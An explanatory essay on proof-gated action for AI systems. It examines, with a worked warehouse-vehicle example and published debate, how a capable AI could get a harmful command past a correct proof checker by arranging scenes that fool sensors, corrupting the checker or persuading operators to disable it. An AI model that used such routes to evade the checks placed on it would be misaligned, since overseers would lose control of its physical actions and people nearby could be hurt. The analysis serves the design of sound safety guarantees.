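# The argument that a capable AI could defeat proof-gated action by manipulating sensor inputs

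## How a proof-gated device works and what its proof takes for granted

Under proof-gated action, a device carries out a physical action only after a small trusted program or chip, the checker, has verified a formal proof that the action meets a safety specification. The specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. Anyone can supply the proof, including an untrusted AI system. The idea descends from *proof-carrying code*, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in the late 1990s. In that scheme, a stranger supplies a program with a proof that it respects the host's safety rules, and the host checks the proof before running the program. Since 2023 several researchers have proposed extending this to drones, laboratory machines and vehicles, to get useful work out of AI systems that may be more capable than the people in charge of them.

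A proof about a physical action relies on a description of the situation, which the device gets from sensors. An AI that can influence the scene in front of the sensors, the timing of their readings, or the sensors themselves may be able to make the description false while the proof stays valid. The checker would then release a harmful command despite working correctly. How serious this threat is depends on exactly what the proof covers and what it assumes.

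### Why an untrusted AI can write the proof

Formal proofs are hard to find but easy to check. Each line follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so checking a proof means confirming each step. Finding one requires a search, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with their length. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), a manifesto by an MIT physicist and a computer scientist, cites a 300-line Python checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics. The checker's running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof, and it can handle any proof in the set theory on which mathematicians build most of their subject. Omohundro's later essay *Regulating AGI* cites a Metamath checker of 708 lines. Both are short enough for a careful person to read in full.

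This lets the AI do the creative work and the checker do the routine work, and nobody needs to know whether the AI is honest. To cheat a correct checker, an AI would have to produce a valid proof of a false theorem, which is impossible however intelligent it is. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore let the AI write both the code and the proof, but never the checker. They want a very strong guarantee. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) explained that he meant "provable" in the sense that the laws of physics would rule the harm out, not in the weaker sense of persuading a judge.

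The usual alternative to proof is testing. In the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) object that testers can find failures but cannot show that none remain. They note that users got round ChatGPT's protections within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. A proof covers every case its model allows, including those no tester thought of. Another alternative is to have a person approve each action. Omohundro thinks people are too slow for this and would become targets for bribery and blackmail, which would not work on a 300-line program.

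For decades, the effort of writing proofs by hand held the idea back. Even a small verified operating system took an enormous amount of work. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, give two reasons why proof-gated systems have become practical now, one being that this effort has fallen sharply as AI takes over the writing of specifications and proofs. The old objection that nobody will ever produce the proofs is therefore much weaker, and the interesting doubts now concern what the proofs are about.

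### Contracts, gatekeepers and guaranteed safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro define a *provable contract* as secure hardware that controls an action by checking compliance with a formal specification before the action happens. They present it as a generalisation of the smart contract, a blockchain program that moves money when certain coded conditions hold. *Provably compliant hardware* provably meets its formal specification, and a provable contract governs its operation. Their examples include a lock that opens if and only if it receives a correct key, a graphics processor that runs only code with a proof attached, and a plane that will not fly into buildings. Meta-contracts constrain how anyone may create or change a contract, for instance through a voting procedure.

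Their example is a terrorist group that uses an AI to design a virus, has a laboratory synthesise the DNA, and spreads the virus with drones. With contracts in place, the chips running the AI, the design software, the synthesis machine and the drones would each need a proof before doing their part. The attack fails if any one of these gates works.

Omohundro describes the contract as a "gatekeeper" between the AI and whatever software, hardware or network it acts on. The gatekeeper executes a proposed action if and only if it can verify the accompanying proof. *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), a programme document from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), instead uses the word for an AI whose job is to fully understand the real-world consequences of what another AI does. Omohundro's gatekeeper is deliberately small and simple, and its only information about consequences comes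 from the proof and the sensors.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 revision of the ARIA programme's thesis, Ammann judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She has redirected the programme toward general tools for formal verification, with cybersecurity as the first application. She also writes that once AI does the proving, trust concentrates "into the specs and surrounding assumptions". One of these assumptions is that a sensor reading is right.

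These designs belong to a broader family called *guaranteed safe AI*, which Dalrymple and colleagues define by three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions change its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee, at best a formal proof and otherwise a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI satisfies the specification *relative to the world model*. Proof-gated action is the member of this family that uses a proof to verify each action at run time.

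The formal version of their definition is worth spelling out, because it shows where the sensors are.

- The world model takes a state and an action. It returns a set of probability distributions over pairs, each pair consisting of an observation and a next state. (A set of distributions, because for some things nobody can put honest odds on the outcomes.)
- A policy, meaning the AI's rule for acting, takes the history of observations and actions and returns a distribution over actions.
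- The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number.

The policy receives only observations, not the state itself, and the world model has to describe how states produce those observations. Every assumption about how the sensors behave is therefore part of the world model, so a proof "relative to the world model" assumes that the sensors behave as described.

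Similar schemes already exist for software and vehicles. Ciliberto and colleagues wrap an AI agent in an "Airlock", which runs a request such as a payment or a hotel booking only if the agent attaches a proof that the request keeps to an agreed contract. The proof must hold however the outside world responds and whatever information is hidden from the agent. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes compressing the evidence into a short certificate that a verifier can check without re-running the agent's computation or seeing its private data. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer reviewed formal methods for cars and drones that learn. *Certified Control* applies a certificate check to self-driving cars.

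### One command, from the scene to the wheels

Take a driverless vehicle in a warehouse. It travels at 2 m/s, about the pace of a slow jog, toward a pallet that stands still in the aisle. Its brakes slow it by 2 m/s every second, and it has a reaction time of 0.25 s, counted from a sensor reading to the moment the brakes bite if no new permission to drive has arrived. The distance it needs is what it covers while reacting plus what it covers while braking:

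v·t + v²/(2a) = 2 × 0.25 + 2²/(2 × 2) = 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 m

The range sensor is accurate to within 0.2 m, so a reading of 1.7 m could mean any distance from 1.5 m to 1.9 m. The shortest of these is just enough, but a reading of 1.6 m could mean 1.4 m, which is too short. The checker therefore releases a command to drive on only when the reading is 1.7 m or more.

Now suppose the AI that drives the vehicle proposes to keep going at 2 m/s until the next reading.

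1. The scene. The pallet stands 2.3 m ahead. Safety depends on this distance, and no part of the device has access to it except through the sensor.
2. The sensor. It sends out a pulse, times the echo and reports 2.4 m. The returning signal, the sensor, its electronics and the data link to the checker together make up the sensing channel. That the number comes out within 0.2 m of the truth is *assumed*. Engineers can back the assumption with measurements, but it is not a theorem.
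3. The state estimate. Software turns 2.4 m into a range, from 2.2 m to 2.6 m. A programmer can *prove* that the software does this arithmetic correctly. The 0.2 m that goes into the arithmetic is still the assumption about the sensor.
4. The proof. The AI submits a certificate, a package containing the proposed command, the reading and a proof that from every distance in the range the vehicle can still stop in time. The step from the range and the world model to "safe" is *proved*. The world model is *assumed*: the speed, the braking, the delay, the pallet that stays where it is.
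5. The checker. It verifies the proof and confirms that the reading in the certificate is the one that came over the data link. Engineers can *prove* the checker's program correct. They have to *assume* that the chip underneath runs the program faithfully.
6. The actuator. The checker passes the command to the motors, which hold the speed, and the brakes stand ready. That the brakes deliver 2 m/s² on this floor, with this load, is *assumed*.

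If the AI could choose the theorem as well as the proof, it could give the checker a valid proof of something irrelevant. Ciliberto and colleagues' Airlock prevents this by deriving the theorem from the contract, the descriptions of the tools and what the agent can see. The agent may supply only the proof. A vehicle's checker would need the same rule.

The assumption about the chip also matters. Omohundro mentions Row Hammer attacks, in which certain patterns of memory access flip bits in a memory chip and break the security assumptions of whatever software is running. A proof about the software doesn't protect against this unless someone has included the chip's flaw in the model. Tegmark and Omohundro want the checking hardware to erase its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering. Even if all of this works, the checker's only information about the aisle is still the number 2.4.

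Tesseract Academy's *The gate you can trust* describes a small self-initiated demonstration in which two simulated warehouse robots share a three-by-three grid, a battery budget and one cell they must never enter. For each proposed move, a 31-line checker recomputes the result, compares it with the proposer's claim, and then applies three safety rules. Across all 1,176 possible transitions, the checker blocked all 672 unsafe ones and admitted all 504 safe ones, and a proposer that lied about the safety of its moves got nothing through. But the proposer could not lie about where the robots were, because the simulation had no sensors and gave the checker the true state each time. The demonstration is decent evidence that a tiny checker can be perfect on a small, bounded model, but it does not test whether a real robot's sensors would give the checker the true state.

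### The sensing premise

In the warehouse case, y is the reading and S(y) is the set of physical states consistent with it.

- Proved: the action is safe in every state in S(y).
- Assumed: the true state is in S(y).
- Therefore: the action is safe in the true state.

The middle assumption is the *sensing premise*. For the vehicle, S(y) contains all distances from y − 0.2 m to y + 0.2 m. Driving on is safe at 1.5 m or more, so the proved line holds exactly when y is at least 1.7 m.

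Suppose the pallet is 1.2 m away but the sensor, for whatever reason, reports 1.8 m. S(y) then runs from 1.6 m to 2.0 m. Every distance in that range is safe, so the theorem is true, the proof is valid and the checker correctly accepts it. But the vehicle travels 0.5 m before the brakes engage, has 0.7 m left in which to slow down, and hits the pallet at about 1.1 m/s.

A better proof from the same reading would not have helped. If the reading is 1.8 m, a theorem whose only link to the aisle is that number is equally true whether the pallet stands at 1.8 m or at 1.2 m. To tell the two cases apart, the device needs another measurement, or a reason to believe that the sensing channel could not have produced 1.8 m with a pallet at 1.2 m. Either of these brings further premises about the physical world. Making the assumption more plausible may be well worth doing, but some version of it remains.

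The premise matters more for some devices on Tegmark and Omohundro's list than for others. A synthesis machine that must not make certain DNA sequences can check the order itself, since a sequence is a string of letters. A processor that runs only code with a proof attached has the code in its memory. In both cases, what the specification covers is already digital, so the set S(y) shrinks more or less to a single point. The plane that will not fly into buildings is in the same position as the vehicle, because it has to detect where the buildings are. So are two other devices that at first look purely digital, since an AI chip that works only within a permitted area relies on a GPS module, and one with an expiry date relies on a clock. Tegmark and Omohundro recognize this and list provably valid sensors as an unsolved problem.

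Rules for software agents can refer to an agreed record instead of a fact about the physical world, an option vehicles lack. In the travel contract that Ciliberto and colleagues use as their running example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent, and one clause allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. Because hotel quality is hard to establish, the parties appoint an "expert", such as a particular AI model with a particular prompt, and agree at signing to treat its recorded verdict as the truth. The clause then refers only to that record, which the Airlock can read without error. Booking a bad hotel doesn't break the contract if its recorded rating is at least 7.

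A warehouse operator could likewise write the safety specification as "never drive on at a reading below 1.7 m". The device would then be certain to meet the specification without any premise about sensing, but it would no longer guarantee anything about collisions. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's constraints hold throughout execution for any agent, however hostile. They treat separately the conditions under which this makes anything safe in the outside world, and they include the tools' descriptions of that world among the things the parties have to trust. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026), which develops run-time proof checking for AI systems, has a similar caveat. Its guarantee covers physical time, uncertainty, crashes and half-finished actions only if somebody has put them into the model or justified how the model treats them.

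### Soundness and precision

If the assumptions cannot be removed, the next best option is to make them allow for too much rather than too little. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a world model that covers all relevant future effects and, where feasible, overapproximates them conservatively. A *sound overapproximation* is a model or set that includes every state or outcome that can occur, and may include some that never do. The fewer of these extras it includes, the more precise it is. A crude model can support a safety guarantee as long as it is sound, though people new to the subject tend to think the model must be detailed.

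Suppose the sensor's real error can reach 0.2 m, and consider what different margins in the proof would do:

| Margin used in the proof | Lowest reading that passes | Sound? | Effect in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | 1.55 m | No | Passes some readings when the pallet is only 1.35 m away |
| 0.2 m | 1.7 m | Yes | Stops no earlier than it must |
| 0.5 m | 2.0 m | Yes | Stops earlier than necessary |
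| Unlimited | None | Yes | Never moves |

The unlimited margin is sound but useless. Designers need skill to find a set wide enough for the assumption to hold but narrow enough to let the vehicle do its job.

The designer faces the same choice about how things move. The running example assumes the pallet is stationary, but a more cautious designer might allow for an obstacle that approaches at up to 1 m/s. The vehicle takes 0.25 s to react and 1 s to brake, so the obstacle could come 1.25 m closer, and the lowest reading that passes would rise from 1.7 m to 2.95 m. This wider model also covers the stationary pallet, so it is sound in more warehouses, but it makes the vehicle slower in every warehouse.

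This caution also makes the device refuse some actions that would be safe. Tegmark and Omohundro argue from Gödel's completeness theorem that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. But this means only that the model contains a case that violates the property, which may not be the actual situation. At a reading of 1.6 m, for example, no proof exists because the pallet might be at 1.4 m, but it may well be at a harmless 1.8 m.

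Dalrymple and colleagues define soundness for the dynamics more exactly. Suppose an abstract description fits the true state of the world, and the world and the abstract model each take one step. The abstraction is sound if the model's predictions still include every description that fits the new true state. In the vehicle example, if the real distance lay inside the estimated range before the step, it lies inside the predicted range after it. A sound model of motion therefore preserves a correct estimate from one moment to the next, but there is no such guarantee if the estimate was wrong at the start. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not suffice, because the answer to a safety question also depends on initial conditions, which someone has to infer from observation.

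They suggest in passing that designers can mix levels of rigour within one system and might want to model the sensors at the highest level on their scale. That level uses no world model, and its guarantee holds in every possible world. Taken literally, this cannot work for the vehicle, because the possible worlds include ones in which the sensor reports 5 m when a pallet is at arm's length. A guarantee that must hold in those worlds too is the case in the last row of the table. Presumably they mean something milder, such as very strong proofs about the sensor's own electronics. Those proofs would cover part of the sensing channel, but not the signal that arrives from the aisle.

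When no hard limit on the error is available, a designer can use a probabilistic bound instead. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case: if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps, then a policy proved safe in the model is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A vehicle that makes ten decisions a second makes a million in about 28 hours of driving. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of safety over those 28 hours is only about 37 per cent. The guarantee also requires ε to be a true upper limit for the steps the vehicle actually takes, which may not resemble the steps on which ε was measured.

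A similar problem has already come up with self-driving cars. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, written at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) asked which minimum requirements every self-driving car must satisfy and how to verify them. Their rule, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, formalises what a car must do so that any accident is attributable to somebody else's actions. The guarantee is real but depends on assumptions. In response to *Proveably safe self driving cars*, an online post that discusses the rule, someone suggested that the whole field call its product "provable safety modulo assumptions", and the post's writer liked the phrase enough to change the title.

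In the warehouse, the assumption to watch is the 0.2 m figure. Such a figure typically comes from a supplier who has tested the sensor on many surfaces, at many distances and in various kinds of light, and it may be sound in similar conditions. But the supplier will not have tested the sensor on a pallet that someone placed to fool it.

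## The argument in its strongest form, premise by premise

An AI that wants a dangerous command released may be able to pick the scene that the sensor has to read. The argument against relying on proof-gated action starts from that possibility, and in its strongest form it has five premises:

1. The proof that an action is safe depends on a state estimate.
2. The AI can influence the physical scene, the timing of the readings or the sensing channel.
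3. At least one influence within the AI's reach makes the estimate false, so that a harmful action looks safe, and nothing in the device detects this in time.
4. The AI's search will find such an influence.
5. Nothing in the proof rules that influence out.

It follows that a valid proof can accompany a harmful action, and that the checker will release the action while working exactly as designed.

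Without the premise about search, the conclusion would still hold as a possibility, because dust on a lens could make the estimate false by accident without making the proof invalid. Search lets the AI cause this otherwise rare error at will.

The third premise requires that a harmful action look safe, because a false reading alone may do no harm. If the sensor reports a pallet one metre nearer than it is, the vehicle merely stops early. Let i be an influence within the AI's reach, x the true state that results, y the reading, and S(y), as before, the set of states consistent with that reading. The premise is that for some i, y sets off no alarm and some action is safe in every state in S(y) but unsafe in x. The true state x must then lie outside S(y), since otherwise the same action would be both safe and unsafe in x. So every attack of this kind has to violate the sensing premise, and a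 device whose sensing premise held under every influence the AI could exert would be immune to such attacks.

### Failures that a true reading would not prevent

The argument grants the defenders of proof-gated action a good deal. The proof is genuine, the checker works, the specification is sensible and the physics is right. To tell this failure apart from others, replace the reading with the true distance, leave everything else alone, and ask whether the checker would have refused. With the pallet at 1.2 m and a reading of 1.8 m, it would have. In the following cases the true distance would not have helped:

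- The AI forges a proof, for instance of the false theorem that the vehicle can stop within 1 m. A correct checker makes this impossible.
- The AI breaks the checker, perhaps by corrupting the memory that holds its verdict. The checker then releases the command at any distance.
- Somebody wrote the specification badly. It forbids collisions with pallets and leaves out people.
- The physics in the world model is wrong. The floor is wet, the brakes manage only 1.5 m/s² instead of 2, and the vehicle needs 1.83 m to stop. A perfectly accurate reading of 1.75 m passes, and the vehicle hits the pallet at 0.5 m/s.
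- The AI persuades the operators to switch the checker off for an afternoon.

The wet floor is the borderline case, because the AI might have spilled the water. It would then have deliberately made an assumption about braking false, much as the argument says it could do with an assumption about sensing. A better range sensor would not prevent this, but the argument extends to any physical assumption that the AI can make false. It is still limited to assumptions that an adversary can influence, whereas the general complaint that proofs are about symbols and never about the world applies equally to every assumption in the model, whoever is in control.

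### What anyone can check by reading the theorem

Two of the premises are about the theorem itself and can be settled without an experiment: that it depends on a state estimate, and that it does not rule out the influence in question. The other three are empirical and may hold for some devices but not others.

For nearly any device whose specification concerns the physical world, the proof depends on an estimate, even if the device was built with attackers in mind. *GUARDIAN* (2026) presents a safety filter for machines whose perception is under attack. The filter lets a proposed command through if it is safe from every state in a set of possible states, under every disturbance in an allowed range, and otherwise substitutes its own command. The safety proof assumes that the machine starts in a safe state and shows by induction that it stays in one. But each step of the induction goes from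 a claim about every state in the set to a claim about the true state. That is valid only if the set contains the true state, which is the sensing premise again.

The guarantee can also depend on timing. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) looks for *forward-invariant sets*, sets of states that a system never leaves once inside. The method divides states and time into small steps on a grid, so the full guarantee requires the set to avoid all forbidden states even after the designer has widened it by a margin for the grid's error. For large physical objects, this margin often shrinks to nothing as the interval between readings shrinks, so the paper lets designers drop it, as an empirical matter, when the interval is short enough. This is sensible engineering, but it makes part of the guarantee depend on how often the device actually senses and acts. The warehouse vehicle moves 2 cm between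 readings if it takes a hundred a second, but half a metre if something delays the next reading by a quarter of a second.

*Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks* (2024) supports the premise that nothing in the proof rules the influence out with a general result. The paper compares a control program with the same program after an attacker has taken over some of its sensors. The attacked program can still do everything the original could, and the attacker may add new behaviours, so a proof about the original may not cover everything the attacked program can do. The paper also measures how far inside the safe region the program stays in its worst case, and proves that a sensor attack can reduce this margin but never increase it.

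A designer can make the premise false by including the AI's influence on the sensors in the model. *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults and Attacks* (2024) does this for robots. It assumes an attacker who can add any signal to the robot's measurements, but the designer must know the set of possible faults and attacks beforehand. The argument succeeds against such a device only if the AI can influence the sensors in a way the designer left out of that set.

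Defenders could go further and say that the argument fails by definition. Dalrymple and colleagues ask the world model to cover *all* relevant future effects, and a misleading pallet is one of them. If the world model left it out, the system was never a guaranteed safe one, so its failure doesn't count against those that are. This is right as a matter of definition, but it doesn't help the warehouse operator much. The verifier checks a policy against a world model, and it can't check that the model contains every relevant effect. Somebody has to judge that on other grounds, and if the AI can think of an effect that this person did not, the device will have a valid certificate but, unknown to anyone, fail to meet the definition.

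### What the AI can reach

An AI that can only submit commands and proofs can still influence what the sensors read, because the checker approves most of its commands and approved commands change the scene. The warehouse AI decides where to put pallets down, which aisle to use, from which side to approach and when to ask for permission. Each of these choices affects later readings, and none involves breaking into anything. It is a stronger assumption that the AI can also influence the sensor's electronics or data link, and this may be false for a well-built device. The operator could not remove the AI's influence on the scene without taking away the work the vehicle is there to do.

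Omohundro, answering critics in online comments, says that proofs about the software are enough if an adversary can attack only through the digital channels the designers provided. If the adversary can also attack physically, he says, designers have to model the hardware itself and prove that it withstands a specified kind of attacker, which "goes beyond today's common practice". If an AI in charge of a forklift is an adversary, it is a physical one, because its job is to move physical objects.

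A system can undermine its own safety figures even if nobody intends it. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver intervening. That figure may stop being valid once human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them. They conclude that anyone who deploys a powerful AI should assume that conditions will drift from those in the tests.

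It is thus easy to grant that the AI can influence the sensor's readings in some way. The argument depends mostly on the premise that some available influence produces the right kind of error, which is far more doubtful. To get the vehicle to drive on when the pallet is 1.2 m away, the AI needs a reading of at least 1.7 m. The sensor would have to overstate the distance by at least half a metre, more than twice the error the supplier allows for. The false reading would also have to pass the device's other checks. Dalrymple and colleagues want such systems to have run-time monitors that look for signs that the world model is wrong, and a trustworthy backup controller that takes over when they find one.

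Even a crude monitor makes the AI's task harder. Suppose the vehicle takes a reading every 0.1 s, in which time it moves 0.2 m closer to the pallet. Each unmanipulated reading can be off by up to 0.2 m either way, so the reported distance can fall by up to 0.6 m or rise by up to 0.2 m between readings. If it jumps from 1.4 m to 1.8 m, the monitor can detect the fault and stop the vehicle. But the monitor would not detect the error if the sensor placed an object 0.6 m too far away throughout the approach, because the readings would fall by a steady 0.2 m each time. The premise therefore needs a *consistent* error. The general argument cannot establish whether a given sensor makes such errors on anything the AI can put in front of it. That has to be measured, and some sensors may well not make them, so it is an overstatement to call the premise obvious.

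### Random error and chosen error

Engineers usually express a sensor's reliability as a rate, such as the number of bad readings per million. This rate is enough to predict accidents when nobody is choosing what the sensor observes, but it may be almost useless when an AI can choose scenes that the sensor misreads.

The (1 − ε)ⁿ bound from Dalrymple and colleagues guarantees safety with a probability of only 37 per cent when the error probability ε is 0.001 per step and there are n = 1,000 steps. The formula multiplies the chances of getting through each step given that the earlier steps went well, so ε has to limit the error probability at each step *whatever happened before it*, not just on average. If an AI causes exactly one false reading in every run of a thousand steps, at a moment it chooses, the average error rate is still one in a thousand, but the chance of a run without a false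 reading is zero.

The limit also has to hold for every policy the AI might follow. A supplier's tests measure ε for the way the testers drove and the objects they had. If the sensor reliably misreads some scene and the AI can steer toward it, then under a policy that does so, ε is close to 1 at the step that matters and the guaranteed probability of safety is close to zero. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest shortening the time the verified output runs before the system needs fresh verification. That helps a great deal with random error, since ten steps at ε = 0.001 are safe with probability 99 per cent, but it does little against an AI that needs only one step.

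Both groups of defenders make this point about adversaries when they argue against testing. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that in adversarial settings someone may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. Omohundro grants that test statistics bound the errors in use if the cases in use resemble those tested, but adds that a system's statistical correctness "doesn't matter to an adversary", who looks for outliers such as an input long enough to overflow its place in memory. But the 0.2 m in the warehouse proof is also a test statistic, so the objection to relying on tests of an AI's behaviour against an adversary applies equally to relying on tests of the sensor.

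A rough calculation shows how much the AI gains by choosing the scene. Suppose the sensor badly misreads one scene in a million. A vehicle that takes scenes as they come has a one-in-a-million risk of a bad misreading each time. If the AI can examine a million independent scenes before it acts, the chance that the sensor misreads at least one of them is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent. With ten million scenes, it is 99.995 per cent. A vehicle that took a million readings without looking for errors would also have a 63 per cent chance of at least one misreading, but most likely in an empty aisle where it did no harm. The AI can search in advance, keep the scene it has found, and use it when a collision would follow.

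These figures depend heavily on several assumptions. A misreading counts as useful if it errs in the dangerous direction and sets off no alarm.

| Assumption about the scenes | Chance of a useful find in one million | Chance in ten million |
|---|---|---|
| All independent, every misreading useful | 63% | 99.995% |
| All independent, one misreading in a hundred useful | 1% | 9.5% |
| Every misreading useful, but scenes come in batches of a thousand near-copies | 0.1% | 1% |

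The calculation also assumes that the misreading is repeatable. If intermittent electrical noise causes it, a scene that fooled the sensor once will probably not fool it again. The AI must also be able to recognise a misreading, which takes a copy of the sensor, a good simulation, or some independent knowledge of the true distance. Finally, it must be able to build the scene in the real aisle. Testing a million arrangements of pallets there, at one a minute, would take almost two years, and a supervisor would presumably notice. Simulation is much faster, but a scene that fools a simulated sensor may not fool the real one.

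However, the calculation understates the risk in one respect, because it assumes the AI picks scenes at random. A capable AI with a decent simulation could start from a scene that the sensor slightly misreads and vary it to make the error grow. It might then need far fewer than a million tries, or it might never succeed because no scene fools the sensor. The numbers illustrate how quickly a small failure rate stops being reassuring, and they aren't an estimate for any actual sensor.

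Dalrymple and colleagues make an argument that could serve as a reply here, although they direct it at the worry that the world is too complex to model. They reason that an AI dangerous enough to worry about must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that accurate enough world models are possible. By the same reasoning, if an AI can predict when a sensor will fail, then a good model of the failure is possible, and the designers could include it in the proof. But the designers don't have that model merely because the AI does, and a hostile AI has no reason to share it. The AI might not even have such a model if it found the scene that fools the sensor by trial and error.

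Finally, the search premise assumes that the AI is looking for such a scene, or at least that its training has rewarded it for something that false readings can produce. In the SmartVault thought experiment, for example, an AI guarding a diamond can make the camera show the diamond in place even when it is gone. A designer who wants a system to be safe with *any* AI behind it has to plan for the search whether or not it is likely.

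### An unproved premise, judged by the defenders' own standard

Tegmark and Omohundro hold that provable safety is the only path to controllable AI, and they begin their case with Gödel's completeness theorem. By this theorem, a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every model of them, meaning every mathematical structure in which all the axioms are true. So if a safety property can't be proved, it is false in at least one model. Because even the largest computers have a finite number of states, Tegmark and Omohundro take this to mean that there is a real way to violate the property, which a sufficiently powerful AI may well find and a malicious one will use.

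The sensing premise, that the true distance is always within 0.2 m of the reading, is a safety property without a proof. Even if we take as axioms everything engineers can prove about the warehouse sensor's circuits, its software and the speed of its pulse, the premise does not follow, because these axioms leave open what is in the aisle and how the pulse comes back from it. By Tegmark and Omohundro's reasoning, there must then be a way to make the reading false, which a powerful AI may well find. Sensor readings are also a form of evidence, and Tegmark and Omohundro write that evidence is very easy to manufacture or manipulate in an adversarial setting and that only mathematical proof is absolutely trustworthy.

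This reasoning holds for a chip but not for the aisle. A complete description of a chip has finitely many states, so somebody could in principle check them all, and finding no violation would itself be a proof. If there is no proof, some state must violate the property. The axioms describe the aisle only in part, so the model in which the reading is false may contain a mirror where the real warehouse has a brick wall, and the AI may have no mirror to put there. Gödel's theorem therefore supports the premise that nothing in the proof rules out a false reading, but not the premise that the AI can produce one.

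Peter McCluskey (2023), in his blog review *Provably Safe AI*, also thought that this step in the manifesto went too far. He would accept it if designers asked for exactly the safety properties they needed and searched for proofs with unlimited computing power. A designer who asks for more caution than necessary and finds no proof has learned nothing about whether the system is dangerous. In later comments, Omohundro makes the milder claim that a complex system without a proof is "very likely to be unsafe", but he also repeats the strong claim that the theorem provides a formal proof of any safety property that actually holds. The sensing premise is a counterexample. It could hold in a warehouse for ten years because nobody ever puts a misleading object in the aisle, and there would still be no proof of it.

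This is a problem for the manifesto's case. If the lack of a proof means that a powerful AI will probably find a violation, then the sensing premise is probably open to attack, and so is every proof-gated device that depends on it. If strong evidence can instead make an unproved premise good enough, then strong test results might do the same for an AI system without a proof, and provable safety is no longer the *only* path. It could easily still be the best one, because a device with a single well-studied assumption is more trustworthy than a device with hundreds that nobody has written down.

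Tegmark and Omohundro list sensor validity as an unsolved problem and note that an attacker might hack a single video camera and alter its stream. They propose comparing several sensors for consistency and call for a formal framework for quantifying and increasing the reliability of sensor information. They ultimately want "extremely high confidence" in the state of a physical system, backed by cryptographic signatures and checkable proofs. McCluskey noticed that this aims to increase reliability without fully guaranteeing it, and he found the messages about certainty mildly conflicting, though he considered the matter relatively minor. It probably is minor for a DNA synthesiser that checks an order against a list, but for a vehicle it determines whether the guarantee covers collisions at all. Extremely high confidence would be enough for the vehicle if it extended to scenes that an adversary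 had picked. A signature cannot provide that, because it shows only which sensor produced a number and that nobody changed the number afterwards. A sensor could produce a signed, unaltered reading of 1.8 m with the pallet at 1.2 m.

Omohundro has a more practical suggestion, taken from cryptography, for premises that nobody can prove. Much of cryptography depends on the unproved belief that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers add this belief to their axioms. He recommends keeping such assumptions few and stating them in a standard form that people can test in many settings, and he warns that if one is false, every guarantee that depends on it may fail too. This has already happened with the assumption that factoring large numbers is hard. It fails for quantum computers, and standards bodies have had to issue replacements. He would also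 like a justified measure of how likely it is that an adversary could violate a given assumption, but doubts that the philosophical groundwork for one exists yet.

Designers of proof-gated devices could routinely state their sensing assumptions openly and in a standard form, but they would benefit less from this than cryptographers do. Factoring is the same problem everywhere, and thousands of people have spent decades attacking it, so their failure to find an efficient method for ordinary computers is real evidence that it is hard. An assumed sensing figure like 0.2 m applies to one type of sensor in one kind of surroundings, few people have tried to break it, and the AI may be arranging those surroundings itself.

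## What published critics and defenders of provably safe AI have said

Most of the public argument over provably safe AI took place in 2024 and 2025, in essays, one short talk and some long comment threads. Critics focused on how little anyone knows about the physical world and how hard it is to model. People rarely discussed an AI that deliberately manipulates what the sensors detect, although both sides made points that bear on the idea.

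### Scarce data and false data

In an August 2024 essay, Andrew Dickson set out five challenges for provably safe AI, the first being that proofs are about symbols rather than the world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to guarantee that the Perseverance rover's landing software would not fail because of its own bugs, but this did not guarantee that the rover would land safely. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes about a fifth of the failure risk to software, so perfect software would leave about four fifths of the risk. He expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of physical behaviour over short periods.

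The second challenge is that the worst threats are too complex to model. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body over years. In 2022 a leading group simulated a single very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, replied that safety needs much less than precise prediction. To make sure a virus cannot infect people, she would check whether any pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells could let the virus in. She accepts that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

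Dickson's third challenge is the one that concerns sensor inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that a model also needs initial conditions. Dickson objects that they say no more about this, since collecting such data is often the hardest and most expensive part of building a model. His example is a fragment of human brain that scientists at Google finished mapping in 2024. The fragment was about a millionth of a whole brain, but mapping it took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, and people still had to correct the map by hand. He concludes that if a safety proof depends on detailed data about human bodies and brains, nobody will have that data soon.

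Ammann replied that only a deterministic model needs complete starting data, and that it is often enough to bound a quantity. She also points to a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The hardest part to model was the soft rubber of the bat meeting the ball, and the engineers got by with three extra springs, which was good enough to beat most people. (She notes that nobody has certified how wrong the springs can be.)

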